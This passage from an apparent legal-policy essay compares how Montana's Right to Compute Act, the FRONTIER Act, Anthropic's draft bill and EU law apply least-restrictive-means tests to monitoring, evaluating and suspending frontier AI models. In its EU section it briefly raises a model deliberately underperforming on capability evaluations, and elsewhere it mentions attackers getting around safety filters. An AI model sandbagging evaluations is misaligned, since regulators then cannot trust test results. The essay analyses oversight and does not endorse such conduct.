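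Roberts's reason for deferring to officials early in the pandemic, which Gorsuch rejected, would give them more freedom at first and less as they learn. This is sensible for a new disease, but developers keep releasing new AI models, and a government could claim after each release that it faced an unknown danger again. The government should have to explain what is different about the new model and why existing measures can't deal with it.

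The best objection to the German standard is that an unprecedented catastrophe might give no warning. Terrorists preparing an attack usually leave traces, but the first clear sign of a dangerous AI might come too late. Warren's disparity of risk argument is strongest in this case, because a government that waits for specific facts may lose its only chance to prevent the catastrophe.

However, the German judges required those facts for an intrusive search of people who were not under suspicion. Their reasoning does not prevent a government from counting chips, testing models or requiring developers to report accidents, and these measures can produce the facts that would justify going further. The objection would be much stronger if the milder measures were likely to miss the warning signs. Before asking to read everyone's work, officials can test this by staging violations and recording which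 ones go undetected.

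## AI laws that adopt the rule and AI laws that decline it

Courts usually apply the least-restrictive-means rule after officials have acted, but legislators can decide in advance whether officials must look for a milder measure. American lawmakers have recently disagreed about this for AI. Montana wrote the rule into a statute in 2025, while a bill now in the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model even when a milder remedy is available.

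### Montana's right to compute

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how the state, its counties and its cities may restrict owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography, so the act could affect almost any state rule on AI.

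Montana's legislators put the least-restrictive-means rule in the definition of a compelling interest, which covers only interests that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". The words "narrowly tailored" alone would not impose the rule under *Ward*, the case about amplified music in Central Park.

This looks like the equal-effect version of the rule, since a milder measure that achieves only part of a goal has not achieved it. But whether a measure achieves the goal depends largely on how a judge describes that goal. Metadata reports might be enough if the goal is to make secret training runs difficult, but not if it is to detect every one.

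If Montana required data centres to report every customer who performs more than 10²⁵ operations in a month, the state's best defence might be that its Right to Compute Act does not apply. The act covers conditions, tests and permits only if they restrict the "common or intended use" of computers, and a reported customer can keep computing. This defence would be much weaker for a rule that required permission before a training run.

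If the act did apply, the state would need evidence that the reports help to prevent serious harm. It would also have to explain why a higher threshold, or a duty on developers alone, would not be enough. Its case would be stronger if it asked only for totals, and would probably fail if it also demanded code. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the state has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet when the harm has never happened.

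A challenger might also have to prove that a restriction infringes citizens' rights to property and free expression. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), the codified form of the main clause, describes the restrictions it covers as infringing those rights, and a judge could treat that description as an extra condition. However, the legislature also declared that those rights include a fundamental right to own and use computers, so it probably meant that every such restriction infringes them.

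A state could use the same defence it gives for its reporting rule to defend reading everyone's prompts. The act protects people's freedom to use computers but does not mention their privacy, so officials could argue that people being monitored can still type whatever they like. Users could reply that monitoring deters them from asking lawful questions, and a court might agree. Still, the act protects people more clearly against a cap on training runs than against pervasive monitoring.

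The act does not define "lawful". If the word meant "not banned by the state", Montana could escape the act by banning whatever it wanted to restrict, and the act would protect nobody. A judge would more likely ask whether the purpose is unlawful for some independent reason, such as fraud. Under that reading, training a large model in order to sell it would be lawful, but planning an attack would not. The exception for unlawful purposes does not help officials who want to monitor everyone, because they cannot tell whose purposes are unlawful until they have looked, and the act protects nearly everyone they look at.

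The act's only duty on private organisations is to write a reasonable risk management policy if they use certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part. The title printed at the end of the bill still contains the words "shutdown capabilities", apparently left over from an earlier draft, but the final text does not require anyone to be able to switch the system off. A policy is a lighter burden than an off-switch but probably less useful in an emergency, especially as the operator is allowed to write it after the system is running. It would therefore not count as an alternative to an off-switch under the equal-effect version of the rule.

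The act's preamble gives the main arguments for a law of this kind: computing brings economic growth and helps the United States stay ahead of its adversaries, and governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions that may infringe constitutional rights. The preamble also concedes that some industry leaders think powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. A critic could add that a state may have to prove that a reporting rule is necessary before it has the reports needed to prove it.

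New Hampshire considered a similar bill, HB 1124, in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026). The bill would have barred government bodies from restricting the lawful use of computing unless the restriction was necessary for a compelling interest. The House voted on it in March and the Senate in May, but it ended up in "interim study" and did not become law.

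Montana's act does not override federal law or restrain private companies, and a later legislature can repeal it.

### A federal power to suspend models

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Most of the bill concerns published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

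The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. "Imminent" means present or impending.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Commerce gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the chance to fix it comes promptly after the order.
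2. Commerce issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must then decide within 30 days whether "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. Commerce can replace the provisional order with a final one lasting up to 90 days. It can renew this any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

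Commerce could limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or to versions of the model that lack a given safeguard. For example, it could bar a model from answering virology questions from anonymous users and leave all other uses unrestricted.

If the developer could remove the danger by taking some corrective action, the order must describe that action. But the availability of such an action "shall not be a precondition" for issuing the order. The bill declines the least-restrictive-means rule here, because Commerce can suspend a model even when a milder remedy exists. The clause makes sense because, without it, a developer could delay an order by proposing one remedy after another while officials evaluated each one.

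Once the order is in force, Commerce must follow something close to the rule. It must lift any part of the order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must answer a developer's request to do so within 14 days. A developer could therefore challenge an unnecessarily broad order almost immediately.

In one respect, this duty is more demanding than the equal-effect version of the rule. Suppose suspending a model would remove all of its risk, while a new filter would leave a risk too small to count as an imminent catastrophic risk. The filter would not count as an alternative under the equal-effect version, because it works slightly less well, but FRONTIER would require Commerce to lift the suspension once the filter was in place.

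Commerce would mostly decide whether the filter is good enough. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, so a developer might wait about six weeks. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary", "capricious" or an abuse of discretion. This standard can require an agency to consider an obvious milder measure, but not to choose the mildest one. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily when it scrapped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone. Commerce would probably have to explain why it had passed over a promising filter, but it would not have to prove that the filter would fail.

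The bill was still before Congress on 20 October 2026, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House had been slow with AI legislation generally. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Benefits that outweigh risks

FRONTIER uses a different test for routine assessments of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed evaluators would check whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

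The bill's definition applies Thomsen's narrow proportionality to releasing a model. It compares release with no release and leaves out whether the developer could get the same benefits more safely. Suppose a model has expected benefits worth $500 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $100 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove 90% of that harm. Under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without the safeguard. A test that compared the extra cost with the extra safety, as the trade-off version does for intrusion, would require the developer to add it.

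The definition also becomes more permissive as models become more useful. A model that might cure several cancers could pose a very large risk and still pass. The evaluators could set stricter methods in the plans they submit for a licence, but the definition does not require them to.

Commerce does not have to weigh benefits when it suspends a model under section 8, so it could suspend one that the evaluators had found acceptable. Leaving out benefits makes some sense in an emergency, when there may be no time to estimate the value of a model's future discoveries, but it is harder to defend when Commerce renews an order for the fourth time.

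### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage as FRONTIER and differs mainly in who decides whether to suspend a model. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

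According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the model's independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

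Calvin's objection is partly right, because the court would already have considered that harm when it decided whether the risk was imminent and catastrophic. But a risk of 60 injuries and a risk of 60 million deaths both cross the threshold, and only the second would justify blocking a model that millions of people rely on. A judge who weighs the burden of an order should also weigh how far the danger exceeds the threshold.

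Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the general approach in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that courts should act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws and said it would keep discussing the standard for blocking models.

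Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI mistakes cannot be undone. He also takes the danger of abuse seriously. He thinks the government already blocks models in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. He would prefer a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court.

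Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to block. Hashim points out that the executive branch has targeted Anthropic, which gives the company some reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic may have both motives, but neither determines how much evidence a judge should require. Cimino compared the draft to workplace-safety law, but Mowshowitz notes that under that law officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. A similar provision for AI would keep a judge involved and remove much of the delay.

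### Proportionality in EU model evaluations

Proportionality already binds everything that European Union institutions do, so the EU did not need to put the rule into its AI law. Under the EU's founding treaties, the institutions may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. This limit also applies when the European Commission enforces the requirement that developers of the most advanced models evaluate them for systemic risks.

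The AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly intrusive powers. The Commission can ask a developer for documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model through the developer's servers or, if necessary, with access to source code. It can also require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw a model. EU law uses the equal-effect version of the rule, under which the Commission should not demand source code to answer a question it could answer by testing the model with prompts.

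Cases are harder when the milder evaluation provides weaker evidence. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. A set of exam questions costs $10,000 to run, while a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model costs $2 million and takes four months (these figures are invented). The trial provides better evidence, so the equal-effect version of the rule would let the regulator demand a trial for every model.

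A regulator can avoid much of this burden by giving the exam first and using the result to decide whether the trial is necessary. If a model fails even the easy questions and shows no sign of deliberately underperforming, the trial is unlikely to reveal anything, so the regulator does not need it. If the model answers nearly all of the questions, the regulator has a specific reason to ask for the trial. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention follow a similar order.

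But somebody has to choose the score at which the trial becomes necessary. EU law leaves regulators some discretion over such technical choices, so a company that thought the score was too low would struggle to challenge it.

### A filter that may or may not work

These texts differ most when a milder measure exists but nobody knows how well it works. For example, officials might want to stop a developer from releasing a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen. The developer offers a filter that blocked 99% of dangerous requests in the developer's own tests, but nobody knows how it would perform against a determined attacker.

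| Text | What happens while the filter's effect is uncertain | Who has to provide the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's act, if a state agency tried to stop the release | The developer could challenge the ban and would probably win | The state |
| FRONTIER | Commerce could suspend the model, for up to 45 days at first | Commerce, but only "adequate evidence" |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer could release the model unless a judge blocked it | Commerce |
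| EU law | The Commission could restrict the model or accept the filter as a binding commitment | The Commission at first, then mostly the developer if it went to court |

FRONTIER seems to handle this case best, at least at first. Forty-five days is long enough for an independent team to attack the filter, and the delay does far less harm than a pandemic would. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing the model immediately would lead to a million deaths, waiting would save 100 lives on average. Under the trade-off version of the rule, weak evidence could easily justify such a short suspension.

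The argument is stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody could take them back if the filter failed. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, Commerce could use one of section 8's partial orders to allow a limited release and watch for attempts to get around the filter.

FRONTIER is weaker after the first 45 days. The same uncertainty that justifies that initial period could justify repeated 90-day renewals, and a court could intervene only if Commerce acted unlawfully or unreasonably. The bill requires a new finding for each renewal, but it does not require Commerce to have tested the filter in the meantime. Congress could add that duty and also require Commerce to persuade a judge before a second renewal. A judge deciding "without deference" at that stage would have test results to examine, unlike a judge hearing Anthropic's kind of petition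 in the first week.

Montana's standard suits a long ban better than an emergency. It suits a reporting duty least, because reporting chip-hours intrudes very little and may be the only way for the state to learn whether it needs stricter measures.
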